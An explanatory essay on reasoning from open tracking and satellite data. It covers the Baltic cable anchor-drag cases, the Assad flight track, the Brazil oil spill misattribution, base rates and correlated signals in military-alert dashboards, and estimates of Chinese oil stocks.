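Prosecutors described a worn brake on the anchor winch, a loose latch on the chain stopper, a corroded pin, and a rusty steel cable fastened in the wrong place, and argued that the officers must have known the anchor could fall. According to the Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), nobody alleged that the defendants had intentionally damaged the undersea cables. The court found that the securing mechanism had failed.

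On 3 October 2025 the District Court dismissed the case. It classed the event as an "incident of navigation" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which left prosecution to the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or to the officers' home countries, Georgia and India. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that the crew dragged the anchor intentionally. But the court held that it could not apply Finnish criminal law at all, so the dismissal was not an acquittal.

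The Helsinki Court of Appeal mostly overturned that decision on 27 August 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* reports that the judges accepted that the anchor's first drop could count as an accident, but not what followed, because the crew had given the authorities false information and sailed on. The judges sent the case back to the District Court for a hearing on the charges. Either side could ask the Supreme Court for leave to appeal until 26 October 2026. The officers have left Finland and are unlikely to face trial, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

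A second ship made a similar track a year later. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship Fitburg, bound from St Petersburg to Israel, dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor across the Gulf of Finland. As the trial closed, Perälä (2026), in *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?*, named an accident, a deliberate act and a hidden technical fault as the competing explanations. The Helsinki District Court found intent and convicted the captain and the bosun, a senior member of the deck crew, on 5 November 2026.

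| | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|
| Distance dragged | About 90 km | About 130 km |
| Damage | Five cables | Two cables; it crossed seven others and a gas pipe |
| Anchor's locking gear | Failed, the District Court found | In working order, the court found |
| After the authorities' first contact | Crew said the anchors were secure and sailed on for over three hours | Ship dragged the anchor for about two more hours |
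| Rulings | First drop could be an accident, later conduct could not; no verdict on guilt | Captain and bosun guilty of aggravated sabotage |

The difference lies mostly in evidence that AIS doesn't carry. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the court found the anchor was up when the Fitburg left St Petersburg and that its lock worked. A drag mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian territorial waters. The judges concluded that someone had lowered the anchor after departure and before the ship left Russian waters. These findings rule out a broken lock, which speed and course records could not do.

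The judges still had to infer what the two men knew. Prosecutors did not allege that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the bosun had helped lower it. The court held that both must have known the anchor was down, and that the aim was to do society as much harm as possible. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

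A deliberate act by a crew would not show that a government ordered it, and neither of these two reports of the Fitburg verdict mentions such a finding. Before the verdict, officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidental and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The verdict counts against the view that all the breaks were accidents, but it leaves open whether the Kremlin directed any of them. An AI analyst that had only the two tracks could properly report where each ship slowed and which cables it crossed, but it would have no basis for calling one crew careless and the other saboteurs.

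### The flight lost near Homs

Early on 8 December 2024, as rebels took Damascus, an Ilyushin Il-76T transport aircraft took off from the city's airport. The whereabouts of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, were unknown. According to LatestLY, the public flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed the aircraft heading towards the coast, abruptly reversing course, and descending from 3,650 metres to 1,070 before its signal disappeared near Homs.

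Charter 97, in *Reuters* (2024), reported that someone had most likely shot down Assad's plane and that "the dictator is most likely dead", citing two Reuters sources who saw a very high probability that he could have died in a crash. A day later Russian media, quoting a Kremlin source, reported that Assad and his family were in Moscow. The Taiwan FactCheck Center recounts a later statement in Assad's name, which said that he had left Damascus that morning and flown to Moscow in the evening from Hmeimim, a Russian air base on the Syrian coast. DW's *Fact check* (2024) pointed out on 11 December that no current pictures or videos yet proved he was in Russia. There had been even less evidence for the reports of his death.

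The track would show that Assad was dead only if the steep descent was real, it ended in a crash, Assad was on board, and he was among those killed. The flight data were evidence only about the descent. In a statement reproduced by Alfapress, Flightradar24 confirmed that the flight took place but warned that some data might be bad or missing because the aircraft had an old transponder. It also said that the aircraft was in an area of GPS jamming, though it called the recorded path "a good indication".

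Some journalists considered alternatives at the time. Proto Thema (2024) asked whether the plane had crashed or been shot down, or whether the crew had switched off the transponder. Lost reception is another possibility, particularly for an aircraft descending to land where there are few receivers.

Interference with satellite navigation is common enough that an analyst should consider it whenever an aircraft appears to make a strange turn. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing in 2024. Jamming drowns out the navigation signal and usually triggers a warning in the cockpit. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the aircraft can calculate and broadcast a wrong position without anyone on board noticing. If the positions of other nearby aircraft jumped at the same time, interference may explain the apparent turn.

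A crash should leave wreckage as well as a gap in the track, and probably a fire or witnesses. If the same aircraft began broadcasting again, that would rule out a crash. A video of a burning plane circulated, but the Taiwan FactCheck Center used a reverse image search to trace it to the crash of an Indian Air Force MiG-29 on 2 September 2024. ADS-B has no field for passengers, so even a confirmed crash would have left open whether Assad was on board.

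The two Reuters sources' view was evidence beyond the track if they had heard from the crew or from someone at the airport. But if they had been looking at the same map as everyone else, quoting them only repeated the inference.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, however, attributes the lost signal to the crew's actions and the talk of a crash to Russian disinformation that covered Assad's escape, according to The Odessa Journal's *Defence Intelligence*. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the agency has its own reasons to say this. A deliberate ruse and a decoy flight should both be considered, but the track is no better evidence for a ruse than for an old transponder in a jammed area.

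### The tanker blamed for Brazil's oil spill

In all these cases the ship or aircraft had made the journey, and the mistake was in interpreting it. The search for the source of Brazil's 2019 oil spill went wrong at an earlier step, because it relied on a false position.

Oil began reaching beaches in north-eastern Brazil on 30 August 2019. That November, Humberto Barbosa, director of LAPIS, a satellite-image laboratory at the Federal University of Alagoas, told Brazil's Chamber of Deputies that the tanker Voyager I appeared to be responsible. Mongabay (2019) reported his evidence, which included satellite images from 19 to 24 July showing two slicks off the coast. Barbosa said that the slicks fitted the ship's normal speed and course, and that its transponder had been off in that region. Asked about contrary data, he told Mongabay that LAPIS had identified the ship's transponder signal off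 Brazil.

Two outside analysts immediately doubted this. Emmanuel Belostrino of Kpler, a company that tracks commodity shipments, found signals from the Voyager I off India on 6 July and 24 July. Kpler calculated that a one-way voyage from the Indian port of Vadinar to Venezuela around the Cape of Good Hope takes 35 days at 12 knots. Bjorn Bergman of SkyTruth, a group that monitors pollution from satellite data, said he had seen nothing to confirm that the ship left port in India in July.

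Their doubts were correct, and the reasoning is a good model for inference from open data. It addressed where the ship was and needed no theory about its crew. Brazil is closer to India than Venezuela is, but the owner's representative put the distance at 11,000 kilometres. Even in a straight line across Africa, a return trip in 18 days would require an average speed of about 27 knots, more than double Kpler's figure. No reasonable correction to the speed or the route could account for that difference.

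If one AIS position could be false, so could the signals from India, so checking them required a source that did not depend on AIS. The Marshall Islands, where the ship was registered, confirmed that its Long Range Identification and Tracking data, which come through a separate reporting system, put the ship near Vadinar from 20 June to 21 August. Mongabay received that statement through Navigate Response, which was working for the ship's owner, but the statement attributes the data to the Marshall Islands and gives exact dates.

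Eno, whose firm took weeks to get the accusations withdrawn, says an error in the AIS data had placed the ship in the Atlantic for about 24 hours. Some of those involved apparently took this "unusual" movement as a further reason for suspicion. A jump between oceans should have made them doubt the position. Any analyst, human or AI, can check for such jumps automatically by dividing the distance between consecutive positions by the time between them and flagging speeds the ship could not reach.

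The match between the slicks and the ship's speed and course was weaker evidence than it sounded. LAPIS itself counted 111 ships passing the eastern tip of Brazil between 19 and 24 July. The match would have singled out the Voyager I only if few of the other ships fitted the slicks as closely, and Mongabay's account does not include that comparison.

Clearing the Voyager I did not show which ship was responsible. Brazilian authorities had already accused a Greek tanker, the Bouboulina, which Barbosa had judged was probably not responsible, according to TradeWinds. The Brazilian Report found in unsealed documents that a navy inquiry that ended in October 2020 had named the Bouboulina and two other tankers as possible sources. The Federal Police eventually concluded that a Greek-flagged tanker was responsible, according to gCaptain, which did not name the ship.

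In SkyTruth's *Unusual Behavior by Tankers Near Brazil Oil Spill* (2019), Bergman described the suspicious track of The Amigo, a 133-metre tanker built to carry asphalt and bitumen, which had loitered near the likely origin of the spill. He looked for satellite images of the area from 24 to 26 July, when the ship was drifting there, and found nothing useful. He published the track anyway, but called any link between the tanker and the oil "purely speculative".

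## Working out how much an unusual pattern proves

The Amigo's loitering off Brazil was unusual, but tankers also loiter for reasons unrelated to oil spills. Likewise, if an AI analyst reports a rare build-up of military aircraft and predicts an attack, a reviewer needs to know how often attacks happen, how often such a build-up comes before one, and how often it appears when no attack follows.

The arithmetic is the same for human and AI analysts. The real examples here are the published rules of two websites that process live tracking data, and public records of air exercises. None of them tests a language model, so they show where an unwarranted conclusion could come from but don't measure how often a model would draw it.

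### Bayes' rule with assumed numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

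The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

As an invented example, suppose an attack begins in 1% of weeks in some region, which is the base rate. A surge of tanker aircraft, which refuel other aircraft in flight, comes before 80% of attacks and appears in 10% of other weeks. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8, so after a surge the odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of 8 in 107, or about 7.5%.

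Counting weeks gives the same answer:

| In 1,000 weeks | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack follows | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No attack follows | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 weeks with surges lead to an attack, so the chance of an attack after a surge is about 7.5%. The 80% figure is the share of the 10 weeks with attacks that had a surge beforehand, not the chance of an attack after a surge. A surge makes an attack more than seven times as likely as before, but still improbable.

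Even if a surge came before every attack, the probability would rise only to 9%. Reducing the share of other weeks with a surge from 10% to 5% would instead raise it to 14%. The base rate matters most. With attacks in 0.1% of weeks, the same surge gives a probability of 0.8%, and with attacks in 10% of weeks it gives 47%. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the flight data and still reach very different forecasts, so a report that predicts an attack should state the base rate it started from.

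### Two signals that are really one

Suppose the AI analyst also notices a surge of radar aircraft. On its own, this signal has the same record as the tankers, appearing before 80% of attacks and in 10% of other weeks. If the two signals were independent, the analyst could multiply by 8 again, giving odds of 64 to 99, or a probability of about 39%.

But tankers and radar aircraft usually deploy together, whatever the reason, so the analyst who multiplied by 8 twice counted one deployment as two pieces of evidence. If radar aircraft accompany the tankers in 95% of the surges before attacks and in 90% of other surges, the second likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. Seeing the radar aircraft then raises the probability of an attack only from 7.5% to about 8%.

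The three supposed signs of secrecy around the Halden Rose had the same flaw, since one ordinary fuel transfer could have produced all of them. Software can also make this mistake. World Monitor, the AI dashboard with millions of visits, displays more than 450 data sources, and its creator, Elie Habib, told Forster that the next step was "extracting the signals from the noise". Fixed formulas raise most of the dashboard's alerts, and an "AI Insights" panel turns the results into a written brief, so an overconfident label in the formulas can end up in the brief as a finding.

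One of those formulas scores how far a trouble spot is escalating. According to World Monitor, the changing part of the score combines news activity (35%), the instability of the host country (25%), alerts about different events in one place (25%) and military activity nearby (15%). Military flights count towards the last three, so the arrival of one group of aircraft can raise all of them. If journalists write about the aircraft, the news activity part rises too.

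World Monitor's result is a score from 1 to 5, not a probability, so we can't say how many percentage points the repetition adds to it. But a reader who treats a rise in all four parts as four separate confirmations is making the same error that turned 8% into 39%.

### Strike or exercise

World Monitor goes further with one combination of aircraft. It states that tankers, fighters and AWACS (aircraft with a large radar, which also direct other aircraft) together indicate "strike packaging, not routine training". A strike package is a group of aircraft assembled for an attack. World Monitor's *Military Tracking* sets minimum numbers for each region before the label "STRIKE CAPABLE" appears:

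| Region | Tankers | AWACS | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Taiwan Strait | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Korean Peninsula | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Israel and Gaza | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The label is defensible as a statement about capability, because a force with all three types can do things that fighters alone can't. But "not routine training" is a claim about purpose, and records of exercises contradict it.

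The US and South Korean air forces hold an exercise called Freedom Flag twice a year. In *31st Air Task Force implements Air Expeditionary Wing model at Freedom Flag*, White, a US Air Force officer, calls the April 2026 edition a "routine training event". Crews flew more than 500 sorties in under two weeks, some of them practising attacks, and an aerial refuelling squadron took part. The exercise included all three types of aircraft in World Monitor's rule, which are fighters, refuelling aircraft and radar aircraft. Stars and Stripes (2026) lists American F-16 and F/A-18 fighters and E-3G AWACS radar aircraft. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026), citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, adds South Korean F-15K and F-35A fighters, the KC-330, which can refuel other aircraft, and the E-737 radar aircraft.

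It was no exception. Asia Business Daily reported that more than 110 aircraft, including South Korean and Australian tankers, took part in the first Freedom Flag in October 2024. World Monitor did not exist in 2024, and its alert may not have gone off in April 2026 either. None of these accounts gives the number of tankers in the air at one time, and some military aircraft don't broadcast their positions. But the accounts do show that the combination is a normal part of training.

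They also set a rough limit on how much the combination can prove. Two exercises of about two weeks each take up four weeks of the year, or 7.7%. If the combination appears in each of those weeks and would also appear before every real attack, the likelihood ratio is at most 100 divided by 7.7, or 13. With a base rate of 1% a week, a ratio of 13 would put the probability of an attack at about 12%. The real limit is lower, because this count leaves out every other exercise around Korea.

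Some bases have the whole combination permanently. World Monitor's Taiwan Strait region extends east to 130°E, which includes the Japanese island of Okinawa, about 600 kilometres from Taiwan. An undated fact sheet from Kadena Air Base on Okinawa lists two squadrons of F-15 fighters, one of KC-135 tankers and one of E-3 AWACS aircraft, all in one American wing. Kadena Air Base's *18th Operations Group* gives the wing's strength as about 80 aircraft. A photo caption on DefenceTalk's *e-3 sentry* page describes all three types taxiing together there during a "routine wing readiness exercise".

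A tanker surge can also support transport aircraft. An August 2025 report listed on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission planning* page described ten tankers moving to refuel six C-17 transports on their way to drop paratroopers in Australia. Large exercises are also frequent. Nellis Air Force Base's *Red Flag-Nellis* lists three Red Flag air combat exercises a year in Nevada, and a typical one includes fighters, tankers and AWACS aircraft, according to the aviation site Skytrailer. Nevada is outside World Monitor's regions, so Red Flag wouldn't set off an alert, but it is further evidence that air forces practise with this mix of aircraft.

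Another of the site's rules flags military aircraft outside their home regions. It lists Alaska as the only home region of the US Air Force and Navy, so American aircraft over the Persian Gulf count as out of place. Yet the same page lists Al Udeid and Al Dhafra, two Gulf bases that American forces use, among the key bases there. Two or three aircraft are typically enough for an alert, and the site ranks US Air Force flights there as critical, giving the reason as "Potential strike package". If a few American military aircraft are over the Gulf on almost any day, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the alert proves almost nothing.

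The strike rule is much more informative when an analyst checks it against the exercise calendar. South Korea announced the April 2026 exercise a day before it began. During an announced exercise, the combination is likely whether or not an attack is coming, so it is stronger evidence when no exercise is under way. Exercises can also be cover for real preparations, as Russia's were before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so an announcement makes the aircraft weaker evidence of an attack but doesn't rule one out. World Monitor's table of alert levels accounts for this once, by describing "Elevated" as possible exercises.

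### How many alarms chance produces

World Monitor uses a separate set of rules to flag unusually high counts. It tracks six types of event: military flights, naval vessels, protests, news, gaps in AIS tracks and fires seen by satellite. It measures how far each new count is above the average in standard deviations, which reflect how much the counts normally vary. A count 1.5 standard deviations above average gets a medium alert, 2 a high alert and 3 a critical one.

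If the site runs this test for nine regions, the number on its military posture map, each round has 54 tests. Nine is an assumption, since the query tool described by World Monitor uses a single "global" region unless the user names another. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, chance alone gives these results:

| Standard deviations above average | Chance in one test | Expected alerts in 54 tests |
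|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 6.7% | 3.6 |
| 2 or more | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| 3 or more | 0.13% | 0.07 |

With one round a day, that makes about 1,300 alerts a year, and a critical one roughly every two weeks, even when nothing unusual is happening. If the six types of event are related, the expected numbers stay the same, but the alerts arrive in clusters, which look more like a crisis.

An AI analyst that reports only the most striking of the 54 results will nearly always have something to write about. The reader can't tell that there were 53 other chances to find something unless the report gives the number of tests. One remedy is to raise the threshold for each test to roughly 3.1 standard deviations, which would keep the chance of any false alert in a round to about 5%. However, the system would then miss more real changes.

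The table also understates how often alerts will occur by chance, because counts of rare events don't follow a bell curve. If a region averages one protest a day, each independent of the others, the standard deviation is also one, so four protests are enough for a critical alert. Four or more will occur on 1.9% of days, which is 14 times the rate in the table.

Short baselines make false alarms more likely. World Monitor keeps a separate baseline for each weekday in each month, but only over the past 90 days. The baseline for Tuesdays in July can draw on at most five days, and on the first Tuesday in July it has none. The system waits for ten samples before it reports anything, so it must be using several readings from the same day, which tend to be similar. Even with ten independent samples from a bell curve, the next ordinary reading would cross the critical threshold about 0.9% of the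 time, because so few samples give only a rough estimate of what is normal.

World Monitor also may not always measure standard deviations correctly. In an example of its method, the site describes 50 military flights, against an average of 15, as 3.3 standard deviations above normal. That would be right if the standard deviation were about 10.6, but the page doesn't give one, and 3.3 is also 50 divided by 15. Elsewhere, the site gives "Military flights 3x above baseline" as an example of a critical alert. Three times the average is not the same as three standard deviations above it, and if daily flights ranged from 5 to 60 in a normal month, 50 would not be unusual.

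### Three events in a busy port

The rule for map cells has no baseline. World Monitor's *Geographic Convergence Detection* divides the world into cells of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, about 111 kilometres from north to south, and looks for protests, military flights, naval vessels and earthquakes. When at least three of these types occur in one cell within 24 hours, the site issues an alert. The score is 25 points for each type plus 2 for each event, with the event points capped at 25 and the total at 100. Three types with one event each score 81, so every alert ranks as "High" or "Critical".

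In a hypothetical port city with a naval base, a military airfield and a university, a naval vessel is in the cell on 95% of days, a military aircraft on 90% and a protest on 50%. If the three are independent, they all occur on 43% of days (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.43). The city would get a high alert on about 156 days a year from routine events such as dockers marching over pay, a frigate returning to port and a transport aircraft delivering spare parts.

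World Monitor's *Geographic Convergence Score*, last reviewed in October 2026, gives a similar example. Three military flights, two naval vessels and one protest in a cell on Taiwan's north-west coast score 87 and get the label "Taiwan Strait Buildup". Those six events show a build-up only if six is more than usual for that cell.

In a second example, five military flights, eight protests and an earthquake get the maximum score of 100 and the label "Middle East Flashpoint". Without the earthquake, the cell would have only two types of event and no alert. The site counts earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above, according to World Monitor's *Data Sources*. Including them makes some sense because an underground nuclear test also shakes the ground, but most earthquakes are natural. If military flights increase after an earthquake, they may be bringing relief supplies.

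Several unusual events occurring together are stronger evidence in a place where such events are rare. If each of the four types of event occurs independently on one day in a hundred along an empty coast, at least three types will occur together there on about four days in a million. But a one-degree grid of the globe has 64,800 cells, and if every one were as quiet as that coast, chance would still produce an alert somewhere about every four days. World Monitor writes on its page that such convergence "often precedes significant events", but doesn't state there how often, or how many alerts weren't followed by a significant event. Without both figures, nobody can work out a likelihood ratio.

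### What these systems are good for

An alert is still useful. In the invented example, an analyst who looked closely only during tanker surges would examine 107 weeks out of 1,000 and still catch 8 of the 10 attacks. Ordering another satellite image at a probability of 7.5% is sensible because the image is cheap and missing an attack could do great harm. Boarding a ship or moving troops at 7.5% is much harder to justify, since the action can do serious harm in the 92.5% of cases where no attack was coming.

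Using several kinds of signal is also right in principle, but its value depends on choosing signals with different innocent explanations. The 39% is correct if the two signals are independent, apart from both being more likely before an attack. An order for embassy families to leave might add almost as much to a tanker surge as an independent signal would, because exercises rarely cause such an order.

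Agreement among sources doesn't test one explanation against another. A large exercise increases military flights, ship movements and news coverage together, just as preparations for an attack would. World Monitor presents its demand for several sources as an automated form of "analysis of competing hypotheses", but in that method an intelligence analyst lists the possible explanations and looks for evidence against each.

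According to the site, it is also true that no single stream of data can trigger a critical alert, yet in its posture table the Korean theatre reaches "Critical" at 50 aircraft, with no other condition. A reader who knows the rule but not the table could assume the label means that several sources agree.

Baselines by weekday and month are better than one fixed limit, because military flying varies with the working week and the season. But the 90-day window is too short. Freedom Flag takes place in spring and autumn, so by April the previous exercise has dropped out of the baseline and the next one looks new. With several years of data, the system could account for April being busy. Another of the site's rules compares flights with only the previous 48 hours, which could make an ordinary Monday look like a surge after a quiet weekend.

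World Monitor deserves credit for publishing its formulas, which makes this kind of check possible, and for showing which data sources are down. A record of past alerts and what followed them would be even more useful.

### A tracker that shows its false alarms

A much simpler site, the *Apocalypse Early Warning System* by the Los Angeles artist Kyle McDonald, does keep such a record. It counts how many private jets are in the air, on the theory that the very rich would hear of a coming nuclear strike first and flee. It was still running in November 2026, when an Amsterdam festival showed it as an installation, according to Killscreen's *Apocalypse Early Warning System tracks private jets* (2026). McDonald wants people to laugh at it, as Daily Herald's *Want to track the apocalypse?* reports, but also to learn to see patterns in public data.

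The method is fairly careful. According to the site's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Apocalypse Early Warning System*, the program matches a fixed list of business jets to live ADS-B data by each jet's identifying address. Every half hour it compares the number in the air with past counts for the same half hour of the week, allowing for US federal holidays. The size of the excess sets an emergency level from 1 to 5. McDonald's *Early Warning System* gives a sample level 5 alert in which 521 jets are in the air, 121 more than expected.

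The site describes level 5 both as a sign of "a likely imminent apocalypse", which is a prediction, and as an extreme outlier under the model, which is only an observation about the count. The second description, quoted in SOFX's *New System Tracks Private Jet Spikes as Potential Early Warning* (2026), includes a warning that holidays, sports events or faulty data can cause such an outlier. The site also publishes its archive so that "those historical false positives are visible", which lets readers see how often the level rises and no catastrophe follows.

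Counting every half hour means 17,520 tests a year. Even if chance produced a level 5 only once in 10,000 counts, there would be nearly two false alarms a year. If a nuclear strike happened once a century and always set off the alarm, there would be about 175 false alarms for each real one.

Wilkins reports in *New Website Detects Apocalypse If Billionaire Jets Start Fleeing en Masse* that the tracker's highest spike came on 6 April 2026, the day of a large Iranian barrage against American and Israeli targets. "That freaked me out," McDonald recalled. SOFX dates the spike to 7 April and links it to President Trump's threat to wipe out a "whole civilization". No nuclear strike followed. Holiday travel could also explain the spike, though neither article mentions it. 6 April was Easter Monday, when many people fly home, and the tracker's holiday adjustment may not have covered Easter because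 it is not a federal holiday in the United States.

McDonald advises reading the score alongside other public signals. That helps only if the signals are independent of each other. If the President's threat made some jet owners nervous enough to leave town, an analyst who counts the threat and the flights as separate evidence repeats the mistake made with the tankers and the radar aircraft. The archive can show how common such spikes are in ordinary weeks and at Easter. The likelihood ratio also requires knowing how common they are before a nuclear strike, which the archive can't show because there hasn't been one since people began tracking private jets.

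## Estimating stocks and forces that sensors cannot see

A flight tracker can count the private jets in the air, but no sensor records the oil inside a steel tank or the warheads inside a mountain. An AI analyst that has to report such quantities must calculate them from something visible.

The oil estimates below come from ship tracks, trade statistics and software that measures satellite images. People alone produced the 2011 claim about Chinese warheads, while AI labelled the 2026 images of American bases. None of these cases tests a language model that writes conclusions, but such a model could repeat the weaknesses of these figures if given them as input.

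### From a shadow to a volume of oil

Many crude oil tanks have a floating roof, a lid that rests on the oil and moves up and down with it. When the tank is partly empty, the rim of the wall casts a crescent-shaped shadow on the lid, and the shadow widens as the lid sinks. (A tank with a fixed roof shows only how much it could hold.) If the camera is directly overhead, the calculation is short:

depth of the lid below the rim = width of the shadow × tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

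A tank 80 metres wide and 20 metres high has a floor area of about 5,027 square metres, so it holds about 100,500 cubic metres of oil when full, or 632,000 barrels. Each metre of height holds about 32,000 barrels. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the tangent of that angle is 1, so a shadow 8 metres wide means the lid is 8 metres below the rim. That leaves 12 metres of oil, or about 379,000 barrels.

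Measuring the shadow is the hard part. Kaleem, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Points, Not Pixels*, trained a neural network to mark points along the rim and the shadow's edge. They note that in public aerial photographs of American tanks, where a pixel covers 0.6 metres, the shadow can be only a few pixels wide. For the 80-metre tank, a one-pixel error with the sun at 45 degrees changes the estimate by about 19,000 barrels. At 70 degrees the shadow is much shorter, and the same error changes the estimate by about 52,000 barrels.

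Satellites also often look from the side, which shifts the rim relative to the lid below it. If the camera is tilted 20 degrees along the line of the sun, the 8-metre shadow appears about 5.1 metres wide from the sun's side and 10.9 metres wide from the opposite side. A program designed for an overhead view will be wrong by 2.9 metres, or 92,000 barrels, and will err in the same direction for every partly empty tank in the picture.

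Kaleem and colleagues tested their program on computer-generated images in which they knew every lid's exact position. Its average error was 0.19 metres for the lid's height and 1.3% of capacity for the volume. When they applied the overhead formula to the same measured points, the average error in the lid's height rose from 1.3% to 9.3% of the wall's height.

Those figures don't carry over to real tank farms, because the program had been given the exact sun angle, camera angle and wall height. The researchers also ran it on 6,558 real tanks, but they had no record of what those tanks contained, so they could check only whether the program's results were consistent with each other. About half passed that check.

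### Why more tanks do not remove a shared error

The shadow shows how far the lid is below the rim, but the volume of oil also depends on the height of the wall. For the real photographs, Kaleem and colleagues assumed each tank's height based on its width, which gives 22 metres for a tank 80 metres wide. If the wall is only 20 metres high, the program overestimates the oil's depth by 2 metres, or about 63,000 barrels. If the wall's shadow on the ground is visible, it can reveal the mistake.

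A misplaced pixel is a random error, too high for one tank and too low for the next, so these errors largely cancel in a total. A wrong assumption about wall heights is a systematic error, which pushes every tank the same way. The table compares the two for tanks of 80 by 20 metres:

| Tanks | Capacity in barrels | Typical total error if each tank has an independent error of 1 metre | Total error if every tank has the same error of 1 metre |
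|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632,000 | 32,000 (5%) | 32,000 (5%) |
| 100 | 63 million | 316,000 (0.5%) | 3.2 million (5%) |
| 2,000 | 1.26 billion | 1.4 million (0.1%) | 63 million (5%) |

When a company adds up its estimates for many tanks, the independent errors in the total grow with the square root of the number of tanks, which is about 45 for 2,000 tanks, while shared errors grow with the number itself. A company that measures 2,000 tanks can therefore have a tiny random error and still be wrong by 63 million barrels. Photographing the same tanks again won't remove the shared error. To correct it, the company needs to compare its estimates with the contents of some tanks it already knows.

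Orbital Insight, a Californian company that estimates oil stocks from these shadows, compared its American totals with six years of reports from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) and found a close match, according to Via Satellite (2016). The company had no trusted figures for China, but believed its accuracy there was similar because it used the same satellites and processing. The American comparison is good evidence that the software measures shadows correctly, but it couldn't show whether the company had the right wall heights for Chinese tanks or a complete list of them.

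### The "hidden" oil of 2016

In September 2016, Orbital Insight announced that China had about 600 million barrels of crude in storage that May. It had also found 2,100 tanks, with a capacity of 900 million barrels at the end of 2014, while an industry database listed 500 tanks. Radio Free Asia's *Satellites Find China's Hidden Oil* pointed out that the 600 million barrels were more than double China's reported strategic reserve. The Energy Year went further and described all 600 million barrels as strategic stockpiles.

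But Orbital Insight's total covered both commercial oil and the strategic reserve, while the official figure of about 234 million barrels covered only the reserve, so much of the difference was ordinary commercial stock. The National's *Satellite data shows Chinese oil reserves are probably more than the official estimate* offers two fairer comparisons. The consultancy Energy Aspects put strategic and commercial stocks together at more than 400 million barrels, up to 200 million below Orbital Insight's total. Orbital Insight also counted 301 million barrels in the seven cities with national reserve sites at the end of 2015, 67 million more than the official reserve a few months later. Even that gap may not be hidden oil, since the tanks Orbital Insight mapped there may differ from those the government counts.

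The extra tanks stood in the open, but a commercial database had missed them. The 900 million barrels figure was the tanks' capacity, not the amount stored in them.

Orbital Insight's finding still mattered because China did seem to store more crude than outsiders had thought. The Baker Institute's *Using Satellite Data to Crack the Great Wall of Secrecy* found that in 2017 the company's estimate at times exceeded the stocks reported by Xinhua, the state news agency, by more than 500 million barrels. Xinhua's series covers only commercial tanks, so the strategic reserve explains part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The satellite estimate also left out underground caverns, so the true total could have been even higher.

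### Rival totals for 2025 and 2026

China has not revealed the size of its oil stocks since December 2017, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. Outside estimates for the end of 2025 differ by more than 250 million barrels.

Li's *New storage tanks to lift China's crude stockpiling demand* uses data from the ship-tracking firm Vortexa and leaves out underground storage. TankTerminals' *China's 2025 Oil Imports, December Inflows Both Hit Record Highs* cites an estimate from Kpler, whose ship tracks helped to clear the Voyager I. The trade magazine Petroleum Economist gives its own figure, as does the EIA in *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026).

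| Estimate | Stock around the end of 2025 | Added per day in 2025 | Underground caverns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortexa, in Li | 1.13 billion barrels | 205,000 barrels | Left out |
| Kpler, in TankTerminals | 1.21 billion | Not given | Included by default, as a modelled figure |
| Petroleum Economist | About 1.3 billion | Close to 1 million | Probably left out |
| EIA | Nearly 1.4 billion | 1.1 million | Not listed separately |

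Kpler's and Vortexa's estimates are closer than the table suggests. In early March 2026, Kpler assumed that caverns held about 95 million barrels. Subtracting a similar amount from its total leaves about 1.11 billion barrels, slightly less than Vortexa's total.

The estimates of how much China added are much further apart. Over a year, the EIA's rate comes to about 400 million barrels and Vortexa's to 75 million. The consultancy Rystad Energy's estimate is 430,000 barrels a day, or about 157 million over the year, according to another article from the Center on Global Energy Policy. The EIA explains its method in *Expanding strategic oil stocks in China support crude oil prices* (2025). The agency adds imports to domestic production, subtracts exports and what refineries processed, and treats the rest as stored. Estimates made this way differ by 500,000 barrels a day on average, depending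 on the sources and assumptions, so the agency averages them. If a wrong assumption caused an error of that size in the same direction every day, the total error would reach 183 million barrels in a year.

Caverns can only partly explain why Vortexa saw so much less oil going into storage. Petroleum Economist puts their capacity at 100 to 150 million barrels. Even if every cavern had been empty in January and full in December, at least 175 million barrels of the difference would remain unexplained. Those barrels could be in caverns that nobody outside China has listed or in tanks that Vortexa missed, or refineries may have used more crude than the EIA thought.

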